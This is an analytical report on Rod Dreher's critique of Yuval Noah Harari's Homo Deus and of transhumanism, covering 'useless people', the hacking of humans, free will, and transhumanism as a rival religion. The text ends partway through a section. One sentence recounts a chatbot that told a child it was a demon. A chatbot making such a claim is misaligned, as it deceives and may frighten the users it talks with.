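# Rod Dreher's critique of Yuval Noah Harari and of transhumanism

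## Who Dreher and Harari are, and what "Homo Deus" argues

Rod Dreher is an American journalist and religious conservative. Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian whose books on the human past and future have sold tens of millions of copies. Since 2015 Dreher has argued that the future Harari describes, in which people use technology to rebuild their bodies and minds, amounts to a religion that competes with Christianity.

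Dreher grew up in a nominally Methodist family in small-town Louisiana, became a Catholic in his twenties and joined the Orthodox Church in 2006. For years he was a senior editor at The American Conservative, where his blog drew about a million page views a month by 2017. In *The Benedict Option* (2017) he set out how Christians might keep their faith as the culture around them loses it. *Live Not by Lies* (2020), his bestseller, is a guide to resisting what he calls "soft totalitarianism", a form of control closer to the drugged contentment of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* than to the terror of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In *Living in Wonder* (2024) he urges Christians to recover the sense that God is present everywhere, and warns against seeking the spiritual through the occult, psychedelic drugs or technology. Dreher told Daniel Oppenheimer, in *American Demons* (2024), that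 all his books are in some way a search for theosis, the union with God that Orthodox Christians consider the goal of human life. He was then living in Hungary and writing at least five posts a week for his Substack newsletter.

The Benedict Option is Dreher's proposal that Christians form close, disciplined communities, built around churches, schools and habits of prayer, so that their faith survives in a post-Christian culture. He named it after St Benedict, whose sixth-century rule shaped Western monastic life. But he told Mark Movsesian in a May 2017 interview for the Law and Religion Forum that he was not asking lay people to "run for the hills".

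Harari lectures at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Mosaic's *How Yuval Noah Harari Misunderstands What Makes Us Human* (2019) recounts that he began as a specialist in the Middle Ages and gave that up to write *Sapiens* (2011), a history of the whole species. The historian Daniel Immerwahr puts its sales at more than 25 million copies, and adds that Harari employs some fifteen people to manage his affairs, owns no smartphone and meditates for two hours a day. *Homo Deus* was the sequel. Since then Harari has written a good deal about the political dangers of technology. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, Harari (2018) warned that artificial intelligence could concentrate power in a small elite. The New York Times (2018) profiled him when he was worrying about why Silicon Valley's chief executives liked him so much. In 2023 he wrote in The Economist about machines that mass-produce propaganda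 and scriptures for new cults, and his 2024 book *Nexus* returned to information and AI.

### Transhumanism and the singularity

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human bodies and minds, including ageing and death. Jan Bentz, in *Homo Deus as Utopian Myth* (2025), lists the improvements its proponents want: sharper thinking, stronger bodies, better moods, longer and eventually endless lives, and, for some, better morals. The best-known academic advocate of transhumanism is the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Few transhumanists consider the present human form final, and the more ambitious expect minds to stop depending on biology altogether.

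That last hope usually comes with a belief in the singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence, or its merger with human minds, makes the future impossible to predict. Harari stresses the unpredictability. In a 2015 conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, he said that nobody could imagine what would follow if brains connected directly to computers, because our imagination is still organic. The philosopher Mark Shiffman, in an essay that Dreher quotes at length, stresses the merger. He describes computer-based and brain-based intelligence converging, after which people can move themselves from the "wetware" of the brain into hardware, perhaps permanently.

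The leading advocate of the singularity is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who became a director of engineering at Google. He divides evolution into epochs and places the present in the fifth, when human intelligence starts to merge with its own technology. In a passage that the Oxford Martin School reproduces, he predicted that humans and their computers would be able to "change the nature of mortality".

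### The argument of *Homo Deus*

*Homo Deus: A Brief History of Tomorrow* appeared in English in 2016. Harari begins by arguing that famine, plague and war dominated human life for most of history, and that people took them for acts of God or nature. All three still threaten millions, but in Prospect's (2016) summary of his argument, people have come to see them as technical problems they can solve. One of his examples is that obesity now kills more people than starvation does.

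Harari thinks humanity will build on its progress by pursuing three new projects: immortality, bliss and divinity. The pursuit of immortality follows from his view of death as a technical problem. People die because a heart stops pumping or a tumour spreads, and he thinks each such failure has a technical remedy, at least in principle. As for bliss, he attributes unhappiness to unpleasant bodily sensations, which changes in circumstances can only partly relieve. Natural selection shaped bodies to survive and reproduce, and lasting contentment helps with neither. He concludes that anyone who wants lasting pleasure will have to alter human biochemistry.

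Harari uses "divinity" to mean the power to create and redesign living things. He is thinking more of the Greek gods, who had great powers and many faults, than of the all-powerful God of the Bible. The *Homo deus* of the title is the upgraded humanity that would have these powers. He expects the upgrading to begin with genetic treatments for the sick and gradually extend to enhancing healthy people, with no obvious point at which anyone would stop. Eventually, when technology can alter the mind itself, "Homo sapiens will disappear", in a sentence Bentz quotes, and a new process will begin that people alive today cannot comprehend.

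Harari offers all this as a forecast of what people will try to do, without claiming that they should. Dreher's review of the book for The American Conservative, *Yuval Noah Harari's Dystopia*, quotes him as writing that it is "far from clear" that these are the right goals, and that adopting them might be "a big mistake". In the same passage, Harari says that humanity, given its record and its present values, will probably pursue them anyway, "even if it kills us".

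The rest of the argument concerns authority, meaning what people consult to decide what is good or true. Harari holds that strangers can cooperate in large numbers only if they share stories. Money is the standard example. A banknote buys dinner because everyone believes it will, and it would be worthless if enough people stopped believing. He calls such truths intersubjective, to distinguish them from objective facts and private feelings. For Harari, the meaning of a life is also intersubjective. A church wedding, a Ramadan fast or a vote matters to someone because her parents, neighbours and distant fellow believers think it matters. Over the centuries, these shared systems of meaning break down and people create new ones.

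In Harari's account, premodern people believed every life had a part in a cosmic plan. He describes modernity as a deal to leave that plan behind, in which "humans agree to give up meaning in exchange for power". He argues that nobody could live comfortably on those terms, so people turned to humanism, which finds meaning in human experience itself. Humanists treat a person's feelings and choices as the highest authority, in voting as well as shopping. Harari calls humanism a religion, using the word for any system of moral laws that people believe they must obey, with or without gods. He divides it into a liberal branch, which prizes each unique individual, a socialist branch, and an evolutionary branch, whose followers welcome conflict because they think natural selection depends on it.

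Harari then presents the life sciences as a threat to the liberal branch. He reports that biologists have come to treat organisms as algorithms, meaning series of steps for making a calculation or reaching a decision. A baboon that spots bananas near a lion has to weigh its hunger against the chance of being eaten, and it does so by feeling fear or boldness. On this view, the feeling is the result of a calculation carried out by a body that natural selection has tuned over millions of years, and human emotions work the same way. John Thornhill's *Planet of the apps* (2016) paraphrases Harari as saying that *Homo sapiens* has been the smartest algorithm on the planet for 70,000 years.

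If that is right, the liberal view of the person is hard to defend. Liberals suppose that each of us has a single, undivided self, that this self chooses freely, and that nobody else can know it as well as we do. Harari disputes all three claims. He argues that choices result from biochemical processes that are either determined by earlier events or random, and that neither amounts to freedom. Against the undivided self, he cites Kahneman's experiments in which volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water. The longer of two trials included all the pain of the shorter one, plus an extra half-minute in slightly less cold water. When asked which trial they would repeat, most volunteers chose the longer. The self that lives through an experience and the self that later tells the story seem to want different things, so it is unclear which one a voter or customer should follow.

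The third supposition, that each person knows herself best, fails once an outside system has enough data and computing power to predict her choices better than she can. Such a system could also shape those choices. Harari asks what will become of humanism when people realise that "customers and voters never make free choices" and when engineers can design feelings like any other product.

Harari's last step depends on separating intelligence from consciousness. Until recently, only conscious beings could drive a car or diagnose an illness. Computers now do such things without feeling anything, and most employers and armies care mainly about the intelligence. Many people might then lose their economic value, becoming the "useless people" of Harari's much-quoted phrase, while a small upgraded elite keeps theirs. Individuals would also have good reason to let a better-informed system choose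 for them, first the route home and later perhaps a career or spouse. Authority would shift to such systems one decision at a time because their advice is good, without anyone having to seize power.

Harari sees two new creeds growing out of this. Techno-humanists, the more conservative camp, still put human beings at the top of the cosmic order and want to upgrade them with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces so that they can keep up with machines. Dataists give humans no special status. They believe the universe consists of flows of data, and that the same tools can analyse the patterns in Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, a stock-market bubble and the flu virus. On this view, a human being is one chip in a larger data-processing system, valuable for what it contributes and replaceable if something else contributes more. A superior species might come to treat humans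 as humans have treated farm animals.

Harari then asks whether organisms really are only algorithms and life only data processing. He tells readers to treat his scenarios as "possibilities rather than prophecies" and invites anyone who dislikes them to think and act in ways that will prevent them.

### Dreher's texts on Harari and transhumanism

Dreher wrote about Harari before *Homo Deus* was published in English. *Silicon Valley Mordor*, a post on his American Conservative blog, responds to the conversation between Harari and Kahneman published by the online magazine Edge, which listed the post under 6 March 2015. In it, Dreher asked whether people discover their humanity or manufacture it, and said the future Harari described was the kind of thing the Benedict Option was meant to resist. Later that spring he wrote *Is This Man Dr. Evil?*, a post about the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen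 that does not mention Harari. He saw "an extremely powerful gnosticism" in Silicon Valley. Dreher uses "Gnosticism" to mean the belief that the true self is a mind or will, and the body is material to master or escape. After readers objected to the post, he added an apology for calling Andreessen himself evil.

Dreher devoted the final chapter of *The Benedict Option* (2017) to technology, and borrowed the term "Technological Man" from the Catholic philosopher Michael Hanby. Technological Man sees nature as mere matter and believes that whatever can be done should be done. Dreher published his review of *Homo Deus* on or shortly before 24 April 2017, when RealClearReligion, a site that collects links to religious commentary, linked to it. On 16 May, in the interview with Movsesian, he called *Homo Deus* a "paean to Technological Man".

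Two further posts for The American Conservative concern transhumanism more than Harari. *Transhumanism & Modern Gnosticism* draws largely on Shiffman's essay and probably dates from 2017 or later, since Dreher refers in it to *The Benedict Option*. He wrote *Our Neo-Gnostic World* in about 2021, judging by a remark that Benjamin Wiker's essay on the subject, *The New Gnosticism* (2011), had appeared ten years earlier. In this post, Dreher starts from James Wilson's thriller *Coyote Fork* and describes the dream of uploading consciousness to the cloud as Gnostic.

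Dreher turned his attention to AI in 2023. That year he wrote on Substack about a video in which a father described his son's exchange with a chatbot that claimed to be a demon. RealClearReligion's *Is AI Demonic?* (2025) recounts the episode. Dreher's 2024 book *Living in Wonder* describes AI as a "portal" to what many will take for divinity, in a passage that Bill Muehlenberg quotes in *The Religion of Transhumanism* (2025). On the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times*, Dreher has also discussed the godlike powers people grant to technology.

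This chronology does not cover Dreher's Substack newsletter, which he described in *Our Neo-Gnostic World* as open to subscribers only. Web searches find no post there that names Harari, though some may well be behind the paywall.

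## What Harari said about "useless people" and hacking humans, and how Dreher reads it

Harari's phrase "useless people" comes from *Death Is Optional* (Harari and Kahneman, 2015), a forty-minute conversation about medicine, work and machines. Within days, Dreher copied long stretches of it into *Silicon Valley Mordor*.

### The conversation with Kahneman

Harari started with twentieth-century medicine, which he said mostly healed the sick. Healing is egalitarian, he argued, because doctors try to bring everyone up to a norm of health. Upgrading healthy people has no such norm, and he called it "by definition an elitist project". He doubted the common expectation that upgrades will trickle down from the rich, as vaccines and antibiotics did. In the last century, he said, every human being was valuable as a soldier in the trenches and a worker in the factory. If armies and employers stop needing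 most people, he saw no guarantee that mass medicine would continue.

When Kahneman asked Harari to elaborate on "this dystopia", Harari gave the example of a taxi driver. The driver can do countless things that a self-driving car cannot, but the passenger pays only to get from one place to another, and a machine could soon do that better. Harari argued that thousands of years of specialisation have narrowed most jobs in this way, and that a robot hunter-gatherer would be far harder to build.

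Kahneman then asked the question that opens Dreher's excerpt, "Who decides what to do with the superfluous people." Harari never directly said who decides. He replied that he was a historian and could not judge whether the technology would work, and he turned to what might happen if it did. In the Industrial Revolution, he said, a few countries learned to make textiles and weapons and subjugated the rest. In the next revolution, some countries would learn to "produce bodies and minds", and the gap between them and everyone else would be wider than any before it. China missed the first revolution and caught up 150 years later through cheap labour. Harari thought the countries that miss the second would get no such chance, because cheap labour would no longer have any value.

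When Kahneman pressed him on the social side, Harari said he had no solution and that perhaps the biggest question of the coming decades would be "what to do with all these useless people". He thought food would probably not be a problem, but boredom would. He suggested "a combination of drugs and computer games", but called this "just a wild guess". Kahneman wondered whether the superfluous might fight. Harari expected them to lose, as medieval peasants did, because modern armies need small numbers of experts more than millions of riflemen. This partly answers Kahneman's earlier question, since people without power do not get to decide.

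Dreher's excerpt is long and mostly faithful. A couple of sentences are in a different order from the transcript on Edge, but their meaning is unchanged. The phrase "bread and circuses" is Dreher's own, and it summarizes Harari's answer fairly. But he begins quoting after Kahneman has called the scenario a dystopia and Harari has explained that he means economic and military value, so readers of the post see "superfluous people" without either remark. Dreher also makes the forecast sound more certain than Harari does. He reported Harari as saying that powerless masses under all-powerful elites are the norm of history, and added that this is already happening "and it will only grow". When Harari discusses the same point with Kahneman in the transcript, he says, "it's not a prophecy. Maybe it will turn out differently."

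Dreher kept to what Harari meant, but other critics took more liberties. National Review, relying on a story in the Miami Standard, said the "useless" would be those who refuse to join their minds with computer programs. The psychiatrist Aaron Kheriaty gave the same account in a talk at Hillsdale College. In *AI and Transhumanism*, he also compared the phrase with "useless eaters", a term that eugenicists used for disabled people. But nobody in the conversation refuses anything; the taxi driver loses his job because a car drives more cheaply, and he would lose it however keen he was on enhancement. These critics may have confused two nearby remarks, one about useless people and one about those who "miss the train", who in Harari's example are countries. The National Review piece also has Harari saying that the masses would not stand much of a chance against "these changes", but he said this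 about armies. These alterations turn a forecast about the labour market into a threat against dissenters.

### Useless to whom?

When Harari calls people "useless", he mostly means that employers have no use for them, not that they lack moral worth. The clearest example is a sentence from *Homo Deus*, quoted in The Long and Short's *Superhuman after all*, in which he attributes contempt for the poor to elites. He writes that "at least some elites may conclude" that decent health care for "masses of useless poor people" is pointless.

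But elsewhere Harari's wording is less careful. In the conversation he asked how people will find meaning "when they are basically meaningless, worthless", without adding "to the economy". He also said that in the age of the masses people had value "simply because he or she is a human being", but then traced that value to the trenches and the factory, which makes it depend on usefulness. In *The rise of the useless class*, an extract from *Homo Deus*, Harari (2017) describes people "devoid of any economic, political or even artistic value" and asks what is so sacred about "useless bums" who spend their days on artificial experiences. In context, he is asking what would become of the liberal belief that human life is sacred. He leaves the question unanswered, and a reader might understandably think he has no answer.

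In the *Frequently Asked Questions* on his website, Harari calls suffering "the most real thing in the world" and the standard for judging the stories people live by. An unemployed driver suffers as much as an employed one, so by this standard he counts just as much. But the standard does not give him a right to anything. According to The New York Times, Harari told an audience in San Francisco that human rights are a story people tell themselves. He warned the same audience that it is worse to be irrelevant than to be exploited, because an elite that needs its workers cannot shoot them all.

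Dreher was more interested in who would end up powerless than in the word "useless". Harari had said that the state and the market took over most of the work of the family and the village. Dreher concluded that children from broken families will lack the knowledge and skills to resist whoever wants to control them, and will become "21st-century serfs". His evidence was a conversation with a teacher friend and his late sister's stories from her classroom. His worry about education is reasonable, but Harari's argument gives it little support, because a machine that outperforms cardiologists would also displace people who were brought up well.

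In the book, Harari supported his forecast of a useless class with a 2013 estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk within twenty years. In a later essay for The Atlantic, he wrote more cautiously that such a class "might emerge" by 2050. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics (November 2026), in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. So some young people are having a harder time getting started, but that is far from a class that nobody can employ, and it is too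 early to judge a forecast for 2050.

### Hacking humans

In *Homo Deus*, Harari raises the threat that an outside system could come to know people better than they know themselves, which he calls hacking. This takes data, biological knowledge and computing power. The data starts with what people click, buy and say, and he expects it to extend to blood pressure and brain activity. Biological knowledge lets someone read those signals as anger, fear or desire. Computing power makes it possible to do this for a whole population, all the time. Whoever runs the system can then choose the message or threat that produces the reaction they want.

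Harari's Atlantic essay describes a harsh and a mild version of hacking humans. In the harsh version, a North Korean wearing a compulsory bracelet looks at a picture of Kim Jong Un and goes to the gulag because the sensors detect anger. In the mild version, people go on voting and shopping, while bots that "press our emotional buttons better than our mother does" sell them a car or a politician. Harari thinks the mild version may often make the harsh one unnecessary.

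One of Harari's real examples shows that surveillance can control people without hacking them in his sense, which requires understanding them better than they understand themselves. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted "Good morning!" on Facebook beside a photograph of himself at work with a bulldozer. The translation software rendered it as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him. They released him when they found the mistake. This kind of surveillance may be a more immediate danger than hacking.

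In a 2018 essay for The Guardian, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Is belief in free will dangerous?* (2018), Harari wrote that humans "certainly have a will – but it isn't free". He argued that people choose whom to marry and whom to vote for, but that genes, upbringing and culture, which they did not choose, help to determine those choices. Christ and Pop Culture's *Transcendent Narrative in the Age of Hacking*, a careful Christian reading, grants that Harari does not deny that choices are real or significant, only that they are free in the way most people suppose. Harari thinks the belief in free will is dangerous because someone who is sure that she freely chose a product or a politician has no reason to ask what shaped the choice.

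In *Homo Deus*, Harari goes further. He writes that if organisms lack free will, "it implies we could manipulate and even control their desires" (quoted in Overcoming Bias' *On Homo Deus*). This does not follow, since the weather has no free will and nobody can control it. Hacking people does not depend on denying free will either, since con men and advertisers have always manipulated people without settling whether free will exists. Harari could therefore be right about the danger even if he is wrong about free will, and the reverse is also possible.

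Harari's denial of free will also faces a philosophical objection. He has written that hormones, genes and synapses determine human behaviour "rather than" free will. *Yuval Harari on human rights and biology* raises the possibility that free will consists of these biological processes. On that view, the fact that a decision took place in the brain does not show that it was unfree, any more than the fact that a sum took place there shows that it was wrong.

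Neither of Dreher's two pieces on Harari mentions hacking humans, and both predate the Guardian and Atlantic essays. He comes closest in his review of *Homo Deus*, which reports Harari's claim that there is no free will and that a person is "nothing but an algorithm". Dreher replies, "This is batty", says he has already gone on too long, and refers readers to a piece by the Christian writer Alan Jacobs. He argues that whether the theory is true is "beside the point", because if the people who control the production of ideas believe it, everyone else will have to live in the world they build. This is a good point, and it holds even if Harari is only reporting what biologists think, but it doesn't refute the theory.

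Stonestreet and Leander (2022), two other Christian commentators, supply some of the argument Dreher skipped. In *Can We Hack Humans?*, they accuse Harari of warning against manipulation while removing every reason to resist it. If people are only hackable animals, and rights are only stories, it is hard to say whom the hacker has wronged. Harari would presumably reply that people must struggle for freedom by learning what really drives their desires, and that bad governments cause suffering. The point about suffering works well against the gulag but less well against a system that keeps everyone content.

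### *Brave New World*

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* describes such a system. Near the start of his review, Dreher calls it Harari's favourite book and quotes him on it at length. Harari says that a reader of Orwell knows the world is horrible, while a reader of Huxley senses that something is "terribly wrong" but cannot say what, because everybody is happy. He adds that readers in the 1930s took Huxley's novel for a dystopia, but more and more people now take it for a utopia.

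Dreher answers that the earlier readers knew what was wrong with a life of constant pleasure under state control. It meant giving up liberty, and they valued some things more than pleasure. He agrees with Harari that the West is heading toward such a life anyway, and he partly blames the churches. He thinks much of American Christianity has decayed into Moralistic Therapeutic Deism, the sociologist Christian Smith's name for a vague faith in a God who wants people to be nice and feel good about themselves. Dreher calls it "a Christianity without the cross" and says it prepares people for slavery.

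This is the best part of Dreher's case. Someone who measures everything by suffering will struggle to fault a society that has abolished it, and Harari admits that he does. Dreher can say more about what is wrong with such a society than Harari, who mostly reports unease. Harari also fears that engineered humans would be disciplined and clever but lack compassion and "spiritual depth", and would not notice the loss, but he does not build much on this.

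Dreher is wrong to conclude that anyone who thinks *Brave New World* is a utopia will love *Homo Deus* "without qualification". In the passage Dreher quotes, Harari attributes that opinion of the novel to other people.

### Forecast or advocacy

In 2015 Dreher wrote in The American Conservative that Harari "is not saying he wants these things to happen (though he might)", only that current trends lead there. He was less careful in his review two years later, where he wrote that Harari considers the coming world "a dreamland", "eagerly anticipates" it and "advocates for eugenics". He quotes Harari's caveat about immortality, bliss and divinity but dismisses it as "half-hearted".

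The passage looks less half-hearted in full. Harari makes four clarifications in *We had better understand what is happening and make up our minds*, an extract from *Homo Deus*, and Dreher quotes part of the second. In the first, Harari writes that it seems "patently unjust" for elites to reach for eternal youth while billions remain poor and sick. Just before the part of the second that Dreher quotes, he writes that "this is a historical prediction, not a political manifesto." The third is that people may try for immortality and fail. The fourth, which he calls the most important, is that the prediction is a way of discussing present choices, and if people choose differently and prove it wrong, "all the better". Earlier in the same chapter of *Homo Deus*, Harari (2016) says that staying content with peace and plenty "might indeed be the wisest course of action", though he doubts humankind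 will take it.

Harari's other statements at the time fit this. In an NPR interview in February 2017, two months before the review, published as MPR News' *Are cyborgs in our future?* (2017), he warned that economic inequality could become biological and that such a gap would be almost impossible to close. He wanted global governance to deal with it. He is blunter on his website, where he says he is "definitely not a post-humanist", calls using bioengineering and AI to change humans "an extremely dangerous idea", and says he made phrases like "the useless class" provocative on purpose. An author's later account of his intentions is weaker evidence than the book, particularly when he has critics to answer, but here the two agree.

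Even so, Dreher's impression has some basis in the text, because Harari often writes from inside the outlook he is describing. He writes, "We will now aim to upgrade humans into gods", and a few lines later calls death "a crime against humanity" on which "we ought to wage total war". He is spelling out what follows from valuing human life above everything, which he takes to be the creed of modern culture, but a quick reader could mistake the passage for a manifesto. Dreher also attributes to him the belief that whatever future people choose is good because they chose it. Harari describes that belief as humanism, and he spends much of the book arguing that science is about to undermine it.

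Other readers have complained about how certain Harari sounds. Publishers Weekly's reviewer noted that *Homo Deus* promises possibilities but then "builds a strong case for a very specific outcome", one the reviewer found largely dystopian. A critic at Foresight International objected to Harari's claims that "we can be quite certain" humans will bid for divinity and that nobody can hit the brakes. "O.K., so maybe humankind is going to disappear", Harari told the Times. "O.K., let's just observe." A Christian who expects the same future and finds it an abomination might well take that for consent, but it is closer to fatalism. Dreher shares some of that fatalism, and it doesn't make him an advocate. He "completely" agrees with Harari that people will reach for these things even if it kills them, and sees "a certain inevitability" in it.

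Dreher defines eugenics as taking control of the genome to create a higher species, and by that definition some of what Harari forecasts is eugenics. A transhumanist would object that the eugenicists of the last century had the state decide who could have children, whereas parents and patients would decide about enhancement. But Harari himself fears that the rich would buy their way into a separate caste, which suggests that leaving enhancement to individual choice might not make the result much kinder. Dreher also says that Harari is "calling for" eugenics and thinks it does not matter whether people should do it. But Harari wrote that we "had better understand what is happening and make up our minds" because we still have some choice.

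## The argument that transhumanism is a rival religion

Dreher has never set out this argument in steps, but his two pieces on Harari and his 2017 interview with Movsesian contain all of it:

1. People need a shared sacred story. In his review of *Homo Deus*, Dreher credits Harari with seeing that human beings "require a sacred story to make sense of their lives". By "sacred" he means a story that binds people to one another and to beliefs they consider higher than themselves, with or without a god in it.
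2. Modernity dissolves such stories because it trades meaning for power. The formula is Harari's, and Dreher tells his readers to read it again. He takes it to mean that people who stop believing in a fixed meaning gain the power to remake the world but lose their stability.
3. Technology now promises immortality, bliss and divinity. These are Harari's three projects, and in *Silicon Valley Mordor* Dreher quotes him as saying that people like Kurzweil "are creating new religions".
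4. People receive their human nature and do not manufacture it. Dreher warns in the same post that if they do manufacture it, the future belongs to the elites who have learned "to produce bodies and minds".
5. Transhumanism therefore competes with Christianity for the same ground. Dreher told Movsesian that "an idolatrous new religion" was being born and that it was carrying most Western Christians along with it.

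Dreher takes the first three premises from Harari. By themselves, they show only that transhumanism can serve some of the functions Christianity used to serve. A person might hold both, as many Americans hold both Christianity and the creed of the Declaration of Independence. The fourth premise, which is Dreher's own, makes them rivals. Harari would reject it, since he told Kahneman that *Homo sapiens* is more malleable than we tend to think.

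### Shared stories and the trade of meaning for power

Dreher explains Harari's idea of intersubjective truth using a couple called Bill and Janet. Their living together is an objective truth, and their love for each other is a subjective truth. Their marriage is an intersubjective truth, because it depends on an institution whose meaning other people accept. The example is an odd choice for an Orthodox Christian, whose church considers marriage a sacrament.

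Dreher also changes the meaning of Harari's term "subjective". In Harari's scheme, as *A constructive critique of Sapiens and Homo Deus* summarizes it, subjective reality exists only in the believer's mind. Dreher uses the word for a truth that may be a fact but that a person can grasp only by living as if it were true. He puts the existence of God in this category, whereas Harari puts gods in the same category as money. The philosopher Roger Scruton, whom Mosaic quotes, describes Harari's gods as fictions with real power, which unite people in groups larger than the tribe. Harari and Dreher therefore agree about how a faith spreads but disagree about whether God exists.

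Dreher uses Harari's sociology without accepting his atheism. Harari writes that people keep confirming one another's beliefs until each has little choice but to share them. Dreher thinks this mutual confirmation is breaking down for Christianity in the West, and concludes that believers need the Benedict Option so that their neighbours still share the faith. His conclusion follows, but the same reasoning would apply equally to Marxists, and it has no bearing on whether the faith is true.

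The second premise is weaker. Bentz points out that people sought power long before modernity, and that Harari does not explain how the modern search differed. Harari also thinks that humanism gave people back the meaning they had traded away. Dreher's claim that transhumanism can fill a vacuum therefore depends on Harari's further forecast that science will discredit humanism by showing that nobody chooses freely. Dreher rejects the theory behind this forecast, but he can still argue that people will lose faith in humanism because they believe that theory.

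In 2015, when the Islamic State held large parts of Syria and Iraq, Harari called events there "just a speed bump on history's highway" and said the most interesting place in the world for religion was Silicon Valley, not the Middle East. Dreher agreed. Two years later he told Movsesian that Harari considered Silicon Valley the most important religious place on earth. That is a little stronger than "most interesting" but close to Harari's meaning, since Harari also expected Silicon Valley's religions to "take over the world".

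Harari did not mean this as simple praise. In a passage that Dreher quotes, he predicts "more powerful fictions and more totalitarian religions than in any previous era", which will use biotechnology and algorithms to shape bodies and minds. He adds that telling religion from science will become harder and more important. Dreher could have counted these predictions as support for his argument, whatever he thinks of Harari's wishes.

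### From nominalism to the singularity

In *Transhumanism & Modern Gnosticism*, Dreher explains how people came to think that human nature was theirs to make. He takes this history from an essay by Mark Shiffman, a professor of classical studies, which First Things published in November 2015, according to Mars Hill Audio.

Dreher's account starts with metaphysical realism, the view that things have real natures, which people discover. An eye, for example, is for seeing, whatever anyone decides about it. In his summary, Thomas Aquinas was the last and greatest exponent of realism, and two later medieval thinkers undermined it. John Duns Scotus taught univocity, the doctrine that a word such as "being" has the same basic meaning when applied to God and to creatures. Aquinas had held that such words apply to God only by analogy. Critics of Scotus think his doctrine made God one item among others,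 though the greatest, so that people could study nature without reference to him. William of Ockham taught nominalism, the view that general terms like "humanity" name groups of similar individuals, not a nature they share, which implies that there is no shared human nature to violate.

Descartes then separated the thinking mind from the body and described the body as a machine. Shiffman quotes his hope that people would become "masters and possessors of nature" and that medicine might free them even from the infirmities of age. In this view, the will chooses the goals, reason finds the means, and the body is equipment. Shiffman thinks transhumanists have added only the singularity, which would let the mind change its equipment altogether.

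He and Dreher call the result Gnosticism. The ancient Gnostics believed that a lesser god had made the material world and that secret knowledge could free the divine spark trapped in the flesh. Dreher uses the word more loosely, without the lesser god or the secret knowledge, and in that sense he thinks most Christians are Gnostics too. "We like the power it gives us", he writes. He distrusts plans to win America back for Christ because the people who would carry them out already think like the culture they oppose.

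Shiffman's main target was Steve Fuller, a sociologist whom Dreher calls the leading academic promoter of transhumanism. Fuller and his co-author Veronika Lipinska argue that people fulfil their longing for self-transcendence by taking technological risks, and that society should compensate those who take them. Shiffman objected that Fuller had mistaken Gnosticism for Christianity. Fuller replied in the comments under Dreher's post that Shiffman "has got the theology of it right" and was right to uncover "the hidden Gnosticism". Fuller was conceding this only about his own work. He did not agree that Gnosticism is bad, and he was not speaking for transhumanists who have no interest in theology.

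Harari fits the Gnostic label badly. Juicy Ecumenism's *How Should Christians Respond to Transhumanism?* (2025) reports a talk in which Bentz said that transhumanists hold a Gnostic belief that the body is a cage, then noted that Harari is a physicalist who denies the immaterial soul. Someone who denies the soul can hardly want to free it from the body. Dreher has the same problem, since he calls Harari "a thorough materialist". The label suits Kurzweil better, because anyone who expects to move from a brain to a computer must think that the self is something other than this particular body.

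Historians of philosophy also dispute the medieval part of the story. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes the theologian Daniel Horan's case against Radical Orthodoxy, the theological movement that did most to spread the charge against Scotus. Horan complains that writers repeat the charge without referring to what Scotus wrote. He draws on Richard Cross, who distinguishes Scotus's claims about the grammar of words from his claims about the metaphysics of God. If Cross is right, Scotus could use "being" in one sense for God and for a stone without implying that they are the same sort of thing.

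Others trace the origins of transhumanism differently. The New Atlantis' *Humanism and Transhumanism* connects the modern outlook with reductionist materialism and La Mettrie's *L'Homme machine* (1748), while an essay in the Protestant magazine Modern Reformation calls transhumanism "a resurgent idealism", the view that only mind is real. These accounts are unlikely to all be right, but Dreher's argument does not need any of them. The history is meant to explain why people stopped believing that their nature is given to them, and even a perfect history would not show that they were wrong to stop.

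### Theosis and the serpent's promise

Dreher ends *Silicon Valley Mordor* with the serpent's words to Eve, "Ye shall be as gods", and writes that no thought is more corrupting to the human soul. But he also believes that the goal of life is theosis, or union with God. As the fourth-century bishop Athanasius put it, God became human to make humans divine. The wish to be like God can therefore be good, even though the serpent's offer was wrong. According to an essay in Catholic Exchange, God had always meant people to share in his nature, and the serpent deceived them by suggesting that they could do so without him.

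In *The incarnation and the challenge of transhumanism*, a review of *Homo Deus* for The Christian Century, the theologian Ian Curran (2017) contrasts the source, means and end of theosis with those of *Homo deus*. In theosis, the source is God, who took on human nature in Christ. The means are grace, worship, the struggle against one's vices, and dying. The end is a share in God's life, in which people stop pretending to be independent. *Homo deus* would owe its powers to engineers and acquire them through genetic changes, drugs and implants. Harari imagines customers buying the strength of Hercules or the madness of Dionysus. *Homo deus* would remain independent, and it might be no better morally than people are now.

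Orthodox writers particularly stress that theosis, or deification, comes from God. Bigorski Monastery's *Transhumanism and Deification* describes it as a gift to the pure and humble heart, and denies that anyone can earn it by tireless effort and strict rules. Curran gives effort a role, but says grace makes that effort possible.

The two hopes also differ about death, since Christians expect to die and rise again, while transhumanists would like to avoid dying. The theologian Noreen Herzfeld, in a passage that Muehlenberg quotes, argues that repaired bodies and uploaded minds would still be finite things in a finite universe, and that "more time is not eternity". If she is right, even complete success would not give transhumanists what Christians hope for, which complicates the idea of a rivalry. But the two still compete for the attention of people who are afraid of dying, and someone who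 expects to live another thousand years may feel little need for a resurrection.

The contrast between grasping at divinity and accepting it as a gift matters only to people who believe in a God who could give it. It gives Christians a reason to refuse Harari's kind of divinity, but an atheist will reply that nobody is offering the gift.

### Received or manufactured

Dreher does not propose to abolish medicine, so his fourth premise has to distinguish acceptable uses of technology from unacceptable ones. He does not examine particular devices, so the following four cases are this report's own test of the premise. He does not judge the first two in his pieces on Harari or his post on Gnosticism.

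Hardly any Christian objects to a pacemaker, a manufactured object inside the body that helps the heart do what hearts do. "Received" therefore has to mean something like "in keeping with what the body is for", not "left alone". For this, Dreher needs the realism that Shiffman defends. A nominalist can also approve of pacemakers, but only because patients want them.

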